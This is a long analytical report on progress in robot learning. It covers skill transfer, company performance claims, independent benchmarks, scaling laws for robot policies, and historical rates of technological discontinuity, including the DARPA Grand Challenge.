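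### Why transfer is the main bottleneck

Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main obstacle between demonstrations and ordinary use. Most of the robots they reviewed had extra training on one task in one setting. This can be acceptable in a warehouse, where the owner can keep the surroundings arranged to suit the robot. At home, people buy new pans and move furniture, and no one wants to retrain a robot each time. Some skills are almost useless without transfer, such as opening a lock when the robot can open only the one it practised on.

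Competition from conventional automation makes the problem worse. Understanding AI argues that where it is profitable to put great effort into one repetitive task, companies have usually automated that task already. Makers of learned robots therefore look for jobs that vary too much for a conventional machine but not too much for a learned policy. One Galbot robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse took about 40 seconds to move each box. Galbot also had to train it on every new product, which the company says took about five minutes.

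Training is a fixed cost, so it matters less the more often the robot uses the skill. Physical Intelligence collected about eight hours of demonstrations to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. At $18 an hour, that labour would cost $144, not counting the robot or the engineers. A laundry that spread the same sum over 100,000 towels would pay about a seventh of a cent per towel, but a family that used the skill 100 times would pay $1.44 per use.

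According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), changing the camera angle or starting position after training usually causes a robot more trouble than changing the lighting or background. Pete Florence, who heads the robotics company Generalist, told Understanding AI that new backgrounds are basically a solved problem, at least for his company. But a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip may be unable to do it when the backpack has buckles.

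Rivière and Denain argue that speed is not the main bottleneck, because a slow robot can work 20 hours a day. Longer hours do reduce the hourly cost. A robot that costs $120 a day costs $6 an hour if it works 20 hours and $15 if it works eight. But a laundry would also need enough towels to keep the robot busy, and would have to pay for any supervision at night. Their argument is stronger for homes, where few people mind how long the folding takes while they are out.

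By one estimate, a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000. A professional cleaner in the United States costs $175 a visit on average, so a family that hires one weekly would recover the robot's price in a little over two years. This assumes that the robot replaces every visit and the family doesn't mind dealing with its failures.

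### What companies have claimed since

In April 2026 Generalist announced GEN-1, which it described as the first general-purpose model to cross a threshold into "mastery of simple physical tasks". By the company's own measurements, GEN-1 averaged 99% success on tasks where its previous model, GEN-0, averaged 64%. Those averages match the results for three tasks, on which GEN-0 scored 50% (servicing robot vacuums), 81% (folding boxes) and 62% (packing phones). GEN-1 was pretrained on half a million hours of recordings from devices worn by people, and each result then took about an hour of robot data. Versions trained without the pretraining averaged 19%.

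The company also showed long runs without human intervention, including 86 T-shirts and 1,800 blocks. These runs are good evidence of endurance but weaker evidence of a 99% success rate. By a standard rule of thumb, a robot that succeeds n times in a row could have a true failure rate as high as 3/n, which is 3.5% for the T-shirts and less than 0.2% for the blocks.

Generalist says that GEN-1 makes a broad range of applications commercially viable, which is a claim about the economic threshold. Its evidence covers success rate and speed, but not the cost of the robot, its failures or its supervision. If its figures are right, GEN-1 crossed a technical threshold on a few chosen tasks. The company acknowledges that not every task it attempted reached 99% success, and that some uses would need more than 99%. It is also impossible to calculate whether GEN-1 was a discontinuity, because a single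 earlier model is too little data to establish a trend.

Robots appear to be less reliable when they have less data for a task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports 83% success on short tasks with five minutes of data for each, and 59% with a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. These are again the company's own figures.

In November the Chinese company X Square reported that its model WALL-OSS-1.0 succeeded on 55.1% of 312 tasks with real robots, without demonstrations or extra training for any of them. Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026) cautions that X Square published this figure itself, and that it should not be read as the chance that the robot will obey any instruction in a home or a warehouse. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's predecessor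 a higher average, 60.5% on 15 tasks, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the older one gives credit for partial progress and came after task-specific training.

Earlier in the year, X Square Robot (2026) announced a public demonstration in which its system sorted 10,000 parcels in 5 hours and 14 minutes, or one every 1.88 seconds. This may be a large improvement on Figure's hour of sorting in the Epoch assessment, but the announcement does not include an error rate or the number of robots that shared the work. X Square also gives WALL-OSS-1.0 extra training for jobs like parcel sorting, so fast sorting would not show that the robots transfer well.

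### Independent tests in late 2026

Outside tests show that robots are improving quickly but still succeed less than 80% of the time on most tasks. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks on which the best policy succeeds at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the three months to November.

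An 80% cut-off could exaggerate the change, since a policy that improves from 79% to 81% now counts as a success. But Playground also uses a continuous measure, based on the odds that the leading policy beats an older model, π0. Those odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. On both measures, the recent gain put performance about two years ahead of the previous year's trend. The top two policies are now general-purpose language models rather than systems designed specifically for robots.

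Artificial Analysis, another evaluation company, had nine such models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, completing 61 of its 100 attempts, Laurente-Ticong reports. All nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed a total of only five dishes in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The models had persistent trouble grasping objects. Whenever the robot put a box on a shelf, it did so by squeezing the box between its palms, without closing its fingers.

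Real workplace tasks appear to be even harder. Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a new test of job tasks such as making milk tea and coffee.

*X2Real* (2026) points out that these results are difficult to compare because laboratories use different robots, rooms and procedures. Independent tests on real robots are also expensive, and companies can game them. At RoboArena, volunteers compare pairs of policies. According to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams signed up as evaluators but often did not finish the comparisons assigned to them.

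Even with these reservations, the test results are far below what some people hoped for. In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki suggested that by the end of 2026 robots could handle real-world objects at human speed with 90% general-purpose reliability. With a month of the year left, X Square's own figure for unseen tasks was 55%.

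## Do robots improve smoothly or in jumps as data and computing grow?

Robots did much better in independent tests in late 2026 than a year earlier, but those tests can't show why, because companies were changing their data, models and training methods at once. A scaling experiment changes one of these and holds the others fixed. If errors fall along a smooth curve, a developer can extend the curve to predict the effect of more data or computing. But a curve fitted to results from small models or small amounts of data may not predict an ability that appears only above a certain size or amount.

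### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates error to the amount of data, model size or computing. Its standard form is a power law:

L = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the model's error on examples outside its training data. C is whatever is growing, such as the number of demonstrations or arithmetic operations used in training. E is the error that would remain no matter how large C became, perhaps because the cameras can't see everything that matters. A sets the size of the rest of the error, and the exponent a sets how quickly that part shrinks as C grows.

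| Exponent a | Error above E that remains after 10 times the data | After 100 times | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 63% | about 1,000 times as much |
| 0.3 | 50% | 25% | 10 times as much |

Suppose a model's error is 10 and E is 2. Ten times as much data would reduce the error to about 8.4 if the exponent is 0.1, and to 6 if it is 0.3. Either way, the error falls smoothly, and each tenfold increase reduces it by less than the one before.

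L usually measures prediction error, not task failure. For a policy, it is typically the gap between the movement the model predicts and the movement a demonstrator made. A robot that reaches for a mug from the left when the demonstrator reached from the right has a large prediction error, but it may well pick up the mug. Prediction error can also be tiny when the robot fails, for example if it copies a demonstrator exactly until the last two millimetres of inserting a key and then misses. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse of Precision* that prediction error did not always track success, so they counted successes instead.

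### More places or more practice?

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues studied policies that learn by copying demonstrations. They varied the number of environments and objects in the training data and measured how well real robots handled new ones. According to a summary by Xu and colleagues, performance in new settings followed a power law in the number of training environments and objects. Adding variety helped far more than adding demonstrations in the same setting. For a laundry robot, 1,000 demonstrations from 50 laundries would probably help much more than 1,000 from one.

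This matters for forecasts because a company can multiply its hours of data without increasing their variety as much, so a forecaster who sets C to the number of hours may expect too much improvement. The curve may also be smooth partly because people graded the robots' attempts on a finer scale than success or failure.

A meta-analysis by Sartor and Thompson (2024) also found that robot performance generally improves along power laws. Pooling studies of different robots and tasks is a good way to learn whether improvement is usually smooth, but it can't give the exponent for a particular task.

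### Why precision is expensive

Lin and colleagues studied how robots cope with variety, while Xu and colleagues studied how much data a robot needs to do one task more accurately. Xu's team trained more than 100 policies in simulation, mostly on inserting a peg into a hole, stacking thin blocks and rolling a ball to a target. They varied the tolerance for each task. For example, the gap between peg and hole ranged from 10 mm to 4 mm.

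At each tolerance, the failure rate fell as a power law of the number of demonstrations, but the exponent depended heavily on the tolerance. The last two columns below follow from the exponents for peg insertion.

| Gap between peg and hole | Exponent | Failures that remain after 10 times the demonstrations | Demonstrations needed to cut failures tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 19% | about 25 times as many |
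| 7 mm | 0.58 | 26% | about 50 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 45% | about 700 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 65% | more than 100,000 times |

To get from 99% to 99.9% success, a robot must cut its failures tenfold. A determined company could collect enough data to do that for a peg that fits loosely, but demonstrations alone would probably never be enough for one that fits tightly.

Xu and colleagues fitted a second formula to the number of demonstrations, N, that a policy needs for a fixed success rate:

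log N = m ÷ (P − c) + n

P is the gap in millimetres, m and n are fitted constants, and c is the smallest gap the whole system can handle, which was 2.35 mm for peg insertion. As P approaches c, the required data grows without limit. Narrowing the gap from 10 mm to 4 mm raises 1/(P − c) from 0.13 to 0.61. Because that term sets the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, N, the number itself rises far more steeply.

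The limit c changed when the researchers altered the system. Without the camera on the robot's wrist, it rose to 3.85 mm, which made a 4 mm gap almost too tight for the robot. It fell to 1.27 mm when they changed the demonstrations. The original demonstrator, a scripted program, made two small corrections at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time with a 5 mm gap. Its replacement went straight in and succeeded only about half the time. The policy still learned better from the replacement, because the researchers kept only the successful attempts and the replacement's were less ambiguous to copy.

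So a robot could suddenly improve at precise work because someone added a camera or recorded cleaner demonstrations, even if the trend in the quantity of data stayed the same. The exact numbers are tentative because all the experiments were in simulation, each combination of gap and data had only one training run, and some estimates of the data needed for a high success rate came from extending the fitted lines.

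### A forecast for larger models

Many formulas can fit known results, but it is harder to predict the results of models that were not used in the fit. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) tried this in *RoboJEPA* with world models, which predict what will happen if the robot makes a given movement. Their models predict a compressed description of the next camera image, not the image itself. To act, the robot uses the model to predict the results of many sequences of movements, chooses the sequence predicted to end closest to a picture of the goal, and usually replans as it goes.

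The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The data came from 23 public datasets and 12 kinds of robot. They fitted four formulas to the results of the models with up to 2 billion parameters, then compared the formulas' forecasts with the results of the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models.

| Formula | Forecast error on real-robot recordings (thousandths) | Forecast error on simulated kitchens (thousandths) |
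|---|---|---|
| Ordinary power law | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Power law whose exponent changes with computing | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Broken neural scaling law | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unified neural scaling law | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The models' own prediction errors were around 0.2, so even the ordinary power law was off by only 1% to 2%. This is good evidence that prediction error changes smoothly over the range tested. It is slightly weaker evidence for the winning formula, because the researchers chose it for how well it predicted the errors of these same two larger models. A still larger model would be a fairer test.

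The choice of formula also matters more than these small errors suggest, because it could affect whether a model ten times larger seems worth paying for. On the real-robot recordings, the ordinary power law puts E, the error that scaling cannot remove, at 0.182, while the winning formula puts it at 0.218. For the largest training run, the two formulas give total errors within about 2% of each other, but the ordinary law implies that further scaling could remove about 0.037 of that error, while the winning formula implies about 0.005.

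Zholus and colleagues think their models are close to the limit of their data, because they trained them on the same recordings several times. They expect further progress to depend on more recordings and more varied ones, not just on larger models.

### New abilities on a smooth curve

RoboJEPA's prediction error fell smoothly, but in simulation, four skills each emerged at a different amount of training computation.

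| Skill | Approximate number of operations in training when it appeared |
|---|---|
| Moving the gripper to a target position | 10²⁰ |
| Doing so while holding an object | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Reaching around an obstacle | 10²¹ |
| Pushing an object towards a target | 10²² |

No model succeeded at pushing until it had about a hundred times the computation needed for simple reaching. The pushing test counted any movement of the object towards its target as a success, so it did not have the harsh scoring that, according to earlier arguments about language models, may cause such jumps. The threshold in the obstacle task is easier to explain, because getting most of the way around a kitchen appliance is of little use. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters left the gripper stuck on the wrong side.

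More computation alone did not reliably improve performance on the obstacle task. Under the original training method, larger models often did worse than smaller ones, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. The researchers then changed the last stage of training so that the models predicted ten steps ahead instead of two and used sharper images. With this change, performance rose predictably with computation. The new method also lowered the fitted value of E, the error that was thought to remain however much the models were scaled, so part of that error came from the original training method.

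On a real robot arm, the improvement looked more gradual. Even very small models sometimes succeeded at grasping an object, lifting it, and picking it up and placing it elsewhere. Between the 4-billion and 8-billion models, success rose from 60% to 67% at grasping, from 30% to 50% at lifting, and from 21% to 27% at picking and placing. Meta has released the models and code, so others should be able to check these results fairly easily.

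### Do small models stop learning?

Generalist claims to have found a threshold in model size. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described models with 1 billion, 6 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on 270,000 hours of recordings of real manipulation. The smallest soon stopped improving during training, while the larger two kept improving. The company calls this a "phase transition" and suggests that physical skill may require a minimum model size.

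Generalist's three model sizes are too few to show a sharp transition, especially since two are almost the same. A gradual rise in the benefit of size between 1 billion and 6 billion parameters could produce the same results. Generalist also measured prediction error on a task the models had not seen, which does not show a robot suddenly becoming able to do something.

The plateau also has an ordinary explanation. A small model has limited capacity, so its error usually levels off while a larger model's continues to fall. In the RoboJEPA experiment, no single model size was best at every level of computation. Developers avoid the plateau by moving to a larger model, so the lowest error available keeps falling smoothly even though each model eventually stops improving.

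Xu and colleagues saw something similar on a very small scale. When they trained a small network to roll a ball to a target, more demonstrations brought no predictable improvement, but the performance of a network whose basic layer was four times as wide followed a power law almost perfectly. This supports Generalist's view that a model can be too small to benefit from more data, although the size at which that happens depends on the task.

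Other results in the GEN-0 announcement point to smooth growth. For large enough models, prediction error after training for a particular job fell along a power law as the amount of general pretraining data increased. More pretraining data helped on all 16 sets of tasks Generalist tried. It also raised the average success rate in tests on real robots, where the evaluators didn't know which model they were judging.

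Generalist's formula has no E, so it implies that prediction error would approach zero if the company kept adding data. That simplification can be reasonable within the measured range but would be risky far beyond it. The company also found that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than the amount, much as Lin and colleagues had. The company cites no outside replication of its experiments, which would require a comparable collection of recordings.

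### Learning from people

Physical Intelligence reports a different kind of jump, in which robots become able to learn from a new source of data, recordings of people doing chores. People can record themselves more easily than they can operate a robot, but a human hand looks and moves differently from a gripper, so earlier methods often needed special processing to make the two match.

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, treated a person as another kind of robot. People wore cameras on their heads and wrists, software tracked their hands, and the model learned to predict the hands' movements. The researchers used one model, π0.5, and compared six levels of variety in its earlier robot training, from no robot training to the full collection of robot data, which included many kinds of robot.

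At each level, they then trained one version on robot recordings of similar tasks and another on the same data plus a few hours of human recordings. The tests covered things that only the human recordings showed: tidying a spice rack and a dresser in an unfamiliar home, clearing new objects from a table, and sorting eggs by colour.

The human recordings did not help when the robot had little or no pretraining on robot data, but after pretraining on the full collection, they raised success from 32% to 71% on the spice rack and from 25% to 50% on the dresser. The score for clearing the table rose from 53% to 63%, and accuracy at sorting eggs rose from 57% to 78%. None of the robot data showed sorting, so the robot had to learn it from the recordings of people, and more varied pretraining enabled it to do so.

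Kareer and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations of human and robot recordings. These were separate after narrow pretraining and increasingly overlapped as the pretraining became more varied. The overlap is a plausible explanation for the better transfer, although it might accompany the improvement without causing it.

The researchers' term "critical threshold" may be too strong. The benefit of human recordings was absent at 25% of the full variety and clear at 75%, with only one level tested in between. At that middle level, the recordings did not help with the dresser task and may have made the robot worse at it. Six data points are enough to show that the benefit grows, but not whether it appears suddenly or rises steeply over a range. The scoring probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the egg and table tests gave credit for each object the robot placed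 correctly.

The experiment also used only one model size, so it provides evidence about the variety of training data but not about model size. Kareer and colleagues have since published the paper in the proceedings of a major robotics conference, but peer review doesn't involve repeating the experiment. Repeating it in full would require access to Physical Intelligence's robot data or something similar.

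If the result holds more widely, its effect on robotics could be more abrupt than the curve. Once a company's models can learn from human recordings, the company can suddenly use data it already has. C would then jump, even if a continued to describe how the error responds to it.

### When skills combine

A robot might also improve quickly once it can combine what it has learned. Physical Intelligence says the model described in its *π0.7* (2026) can recombine skills to do tasks it never practised. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, claims that once a model can do this, "the capabilities are going up more than linearly with the amount of data" (quoted in BusinessGhana, *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*).

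For example, a robot that has learned 10 actions and 10 types of object, and can combine them freely, could do up to 100 tasks. If twice as much data teaches it 20 of each, it could do up to 400, four times as many.

This would be consistent with a power law, because the law describes errors and Levine is counting abilities. The robot's error on each action might still fall slowly while the number of things it could attempt grew quickly. Many of the 400 combinations would be useless, such as folding eggs. The rest might not be reliable, because the robot would have to choose the right action and handle the object correctly.

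In the most detailed example, a robot had to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. Given a single instruction, it made a few false starts and then did part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several rounds of coaching, the company trained the part of the system that generates instructions, and the robot could then do the task without a person directing it.

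After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in the model's training data, along with related data from a public collection. These looked quite different from what the robot had to do, so the result is still some evidence of recombination. But the search also shows how hard it is to prove that a task is absent from a very large dataset.

The laundry test was more controlled. The company used a pair of large industrial arms for which it had collected no laundry data, although it had plenty from a smaller robot. The arms folded T-shirts about as successfully as expert operators who were using them for this task for the first time. The operators averaged 375 hours of remote-control experience, which makes this a demanding comparison.

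Neither test shows that ability grew faster than data. To show that, the company would need to train the same model on several amounts of data and count how many new tasks each version could do. Its announcement describes only one version of π0.7 and doesn't include this comparison. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7 combines a language model of 4 billion parameters with a network of 860 million that produces movements.

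Physical Intelligence itself credits the improvement mainly to a new way of training, in which the model's instructions include pictures of the intended result and labels for the speed and quality of each demonstration. These let the model learn from clumsy attempts without copying their clumsiness. An experiment on image models, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, also found that the ability to recombine concepts depended on the variety of the data, not just the amount. Levine may be right that improvement speeds up as data grows, but a change of method explains the evidence at least as well.

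### Smooth in data but sudden in time

A scaling law relates performance to data or computing, while the size of a discontinuity is measured in years, so progress can follow a smooth scaling law and still jump over time. GEN-0's 270,000 hours were about 40 times the 6,692 hours of recordings with robot movements that Zholus and colleagues assembled from public datasets. If the data available to robot developers had been doubling every year, a 40-fold increase would deliver more than five years of growth at once. With an exponent of 0.3, it would cut the error above E by two thirds, which would appear as a sudden improvement in a plot of robot performance over time.

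But data volume alone can't explain every large improvement. GEN-1 had less than twice GEN-0's training data, yet by Generalist's figures average failures on its chosen tasks fell 36-fold. If the extra data were the only cause, the exponent would be almost 6, about eight times the highest that Xu and colleagues measured for any task. Generalist calls GEN-1 a "step change", and it may be one, but a better training method could have produced the same result without any threshold in the amount of data.

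## How often has technology jumped ahead of its trend, and has robotics?

Generalist's claim of a "step change" would be easier to believe if technologies often made such jumps. Between 2015 and 2019, AI Impacts collected past examples to find out how common they are. None of its case studies is about robots, but they show roughly how rare large jumps are, and the same method can be tried on the history of robotics.

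### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for good ones, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. It collected about ninety suggestions, and has not finished investigating about fifty of them. For each suggestion they pursued, the researchers looked for something measurable. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, for example, might have increased the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, or lowered the cost of cleaning it. They often chose a measure based on which data they could find.

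They then estimated the past trend, assuming that progress was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and using the average rate over the current period of growth. They changed the expected rate only after two surprisingly good results in a row.

Finally, they calculated how many years ahead of that trend each new result was, and a researcher judged whether the jump was "robust", meaning that it clearly departed from the trend.

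The main page of the investigation gives these totals for 38 trends:

| Kind of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| A century or more | 39 | 15 |
| Ten years or more, and robust | 20 | 16 |
| A century or more, and robust | 14 | 12 |

Only 63 events produced the 88 discontinuities, because one event can break several records at once. Ten events produced the 14 discontinuities in the last row. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten, from an Egyptian pyramid to the first nuclear weapons.

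The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is probably the most useful example for robotics. Until 1919 the fastest way across was by ship, and ships were getting faster only slowly. John Alcock and Arthur Brown then flew across in a modified bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts calculates that, as a record for carrying a military load, the flight was 351 years ahead of the trend. Planes had been getting faster for years, but this had not affected the transatlantic record because they could not fly far enough to cross. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

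The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the late 1850s, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. That put it about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the even steeper trend in the size of British warships. It crossed what this report calls a technical threshold but not the economic one, because it was a commercial failure. Its owners apparently never filled its holds, and sold it after years of losses.

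### Why the counts are not a base rate

Nearly a third of AI Impacts' trends contained a robust jump of a century or more. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound for technologies in general, because the researchers looked for cases that seemed abrupt and then chose measures that might show a jump. A smaller bias works in the other direction, because they studied some trends over only a short period and could have missed jumps outside it.

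How often discontinuities appear depends heavily on what is measured. Sixteen of the trends tracked what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of a ship, which are desirable but not the product's main purpose. These trends had 73 of the 88 discontinuities. Six trends tracked how well a product did its main job, and they had only two discontinuities, both less than a century ahead of trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but it is unclear whether they made explosions any cheaper. A robot's top speed or the weight it can lift may therefore jump more readily than the number of towels it folds correctly per dollar.

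Technologies that weren't chosen for their jumps give a better estimate of the base rate. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere looked at 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged, mostly from their Wikipedia entries, that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big, and guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard for a robust jump of a century or more. That would be four technologies out of 50, or 8%, which he rounds to 10%.

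His guess of a third has some support. AI Impacts had already investigated eight technologies on his list, most of which he had marked as plausibly having big discontinuities, and found robust jumps worth a century of progress in three. But a commenter on the essay points out that some entries, such as robotics, are very broad. A single jump anywhere in robotics would count, so the rate for any particular robot ability should be lower.

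Sempere estimates that a technology which does have such a jump has about a 1% chance of it in any given year. Multiplying that by the 10% figure gives 0.1% a year for a technology about which nothing else is known. AI Impacts' average is also about 0.1% a year for each trend. The agreement is not very strong evidence, because the two figures depend heavily on judgement and cover different periods of history. Still, 0.1% a year is a defensible starting point for a clear jump of a century or more in a given measure. That is about 1% over a decade, and probably less for measures that closely reflect what users want.

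A forecaster who tracks many measures is much more likely to see a jump. If each measure has a 0.1% chance of a jump each year and the measures are independent, someone who tracks 20 of them for ten years has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one. AI Impacts also reports that 1.4% of new data points were robust jumps of a century or more, but applying this figure to every new robot record would be a mistake, because robotics companies can announce several records in a year, whereas some of AI Impacts' data points are centuries apart.

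These rates are a poor guide to jumps of ten or twenty years, which would still be very important in robotics. AI Impacts found only six robust discontinuities of ten to a hundred years, fewer than it found of a century or more. Smaller jumps are harder to distinguish from an uneven trend, so the method may well miss many of them.

A jump may also signal faster progress to come. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, after a new class of materials raised the maximum temperature for superconductivity, the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, forecasters should not assume that robots will return to their old rate of progress after a jump.

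### Are robots a special case?

A low base rate would matter less if there were a good reason to expect jumps in robotics in particular. AI Impacts examines several arguments for a jump in general AI, and three of them apply naturally to robots.

A robot must be good enough at every part of a job before it can replace a person, and by then it may be far better than a person at some parts. AI Impacts gives the example of a self-driving car, which may be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time it is safe enough to drive everywhere. Bicycle safety could then improve suddenly when such cars become common.

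AI Impacts replies that this should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another. Such replacements are common, so if large jumps are rare, uneven skills cannot cause them often. People can also use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers already do with computer navigation. In a warehouse, a robot can pick the easy items and leave the rest to a person.

This reply is weaker when the skills can't be separated. AI Impacts concedes that a computer's fast reactions are of little use to a human driver who is still steering. The 1919 flight is another example, because nobody could combine the speed of a plane with the range of a ship. A fast, tireless robot might be similarly useless in an empty building at night until it learns to recover from its own mistakes. However, someone who separately tracked its speed and its ability to recover might see nothing unusual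 in either.

Developing the first capable robot policy may take years, but copying it takes very little effort, so one success could soon lead to many capable robots.

AI Impacts answers that almost every product is expensive to develop and cheaper to copy, especially software. This doesn't usually cause a jump, because the new product replaces many copies of something only slightly worse. Copying can amplify a jump that has already happened, but AI Impacts doubts that it can create one. For example, if last month's policy folds 90% of towels correctly and this month's folds 91%, sending the new policy to every robot overnight raises the average success rate by one percentage point. The effect would be much larger if many robots were idle for lack of a usable policy, but then the new policy would itself have to be a big improvement on the old one.

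The first machine of a new kind can be impressive in some respects. The first plane could not fly far, but it was 40 feet wide. Perhaps the first general-purpose household robot will also start at a high level in some way that matters.

AI Impacts thinks the measures on which inventions start high are usually unimportant. If a new ability mattered a great deal, people would already have been pursuing the same goal by other means, and the jump would also appear in a broader measure. In the hotel laundry, the number of towels folded by robots goes from zero to thousands when the first robots arrive, but the lowest cost of folding a towel by any method only drops from 15 cents to 14 in the following year. AI Impacts admits that it may have overlooked jumps in very broad measures, but a forecaster can guard against this by including human workers and ordinary machines in the comparison.

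### From seven miles to 132

The best candidate for a jump in robotics is the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles. (Pratt's later DARPA Robotics Challenge was a separate contest.) According to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, by 2002 more than a decade of military-funded research had produced "only a few slow and clumsy prototypes". DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, then offered a $1 million prize for the fastest vehicle to finish a long desert course within ten hours without human control.

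No vehicle came close to finishing in March 2004. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists how each attempt ended. The leader got stuck after taking a bend badly, another vehicle could not get past a rock the size of a football, and a third flipped over at its first right-angle turn. Nineteen months later, on a different desert route, five vehicles finished. The table uses distances from the 2004 report and from DARPA's (2006) report to Congress. The last two rows are calculated from those distances.

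| | March 2004 | October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of course | 142 miles | 132 miles |
| Vehicles that attempted it | 13 | 23 |
| Vehicles that finished | 0 | 5 |
| Longest distance | 7.4 miles | 132 miles |
| Median distance | 0.75 miles | 26 miles |
| Total miles per failure | about 2 | about 62 |

Only four of the five finishers met the ten-hour limit. The last row divides the total distance by the number of vehicles that did not finish. This crude measure of reliability suggests that the improvement was more than an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. More than one team contributed to it. Team ENSCO, whose vehicle flipped over after 0.2 miles in 2004, covered 81 miles in 2005. TerraMax, a large truck, went from 1.2 miles to the full course.

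We still can't say how many years of progress this was, because AI Impacts requires at least two earlier data points and the 2005 race has only one. That one comes from a different route, which was easier or harder depending on the vehicle. The earlier prototypes show that progress had been slow, but we don't have distances for them on a comparable course.

Without data on the earlier trend, the size of the jump depends heavily on which trend is assumed, as two invented examples show. If the record distance had risen steadily from zero to 7.4 miles over the ten years before the first race, the 2005 result would be about 167 years ahead. If it had been doubling every two years, the result would be about seven years ahead, too little to count even as a moderate discontinuity. Since the course ended at 132 miles, nobody knows how much farther the best vehicles could have gone.

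Much of the improvement probably came from a surge of effort. Applications rose from 106 to 195, and DARPA doubled the prize. The Stanford team that won in 2005 formed after the first race, in July 2004. It grew to about 50 people and tested its car over hundreds of miles of autonomous driving. DARPA reported that all the vehicles were mechanically capable of finishing at a relatively high speed, so the race was largely a test of software. Many of the 2004 failures were also basic, such as driving the wrong way in the start area, and may have been fairly easy to fix.

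Some use of the technology followed quickly. By January 2006 Oshkosh, the company behind TerraMax, had demonstrated an unmanned army supply truck that used technology from the race. But DARPA warned that driving safely in all environments, including among people in cities, was still a challenge. The race had taken place on a controlled route, which the teams received two hours before the start. *Grand Challenge*, a later DARPA account, credits the races with helping to create a research community that, a decade later, had made fleets of autonomous vehicles seem nearly certain. R&D World reports that autonomous vehicles now drive in Austin, San Francisco and Shanghai. Although the technical advance was very fast, widespread commercial use took far longer than the 19 months between the races.

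### Learning to walk in simulation

Legged robots have a longer history than driverless desert vehicles, but fitting a trend to that history is even harder. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) begin *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* with robots of the 1980s that could move dynamically on one, two or four legs using simple feedback. Engineers later wrote controllers that used simplified models of the body to plan each movement. In DARPA's Learning Locomotion programme, which ended in 2009, six teams programmed the same small four-legged robot, LittleDog, to cross rough ground, and four completed the challenge satisfactorily. Most of the control software involved no learning.

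The newer approach trains a policy by trial and error in a simulator. The policy chooses a target position for each joint, a motor controller converts the targets to forces, and the simulator calculates what happens next. The policy receives a reward for useful behaviour, such as moving at the requested speed. Developers prepare it for real ground by randomly varying properties of the simulated robot and its surroundings, so the policy cannot rely on one set of conditions. They also model the real motors carefully. The trained policy takes little computation to run because the robot no longer has to solve a difficult planning problem at every step.

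*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) reports that a policy trained in simulation took the four-legged robot ANYmal through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water, none of which it had encountered in training. According to the paper, earlier published work could not handle some of these environments. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, credit early work of this kind with "a substantial leap in robustness" and say the same core algorithms have since worked on many other robot bodies.

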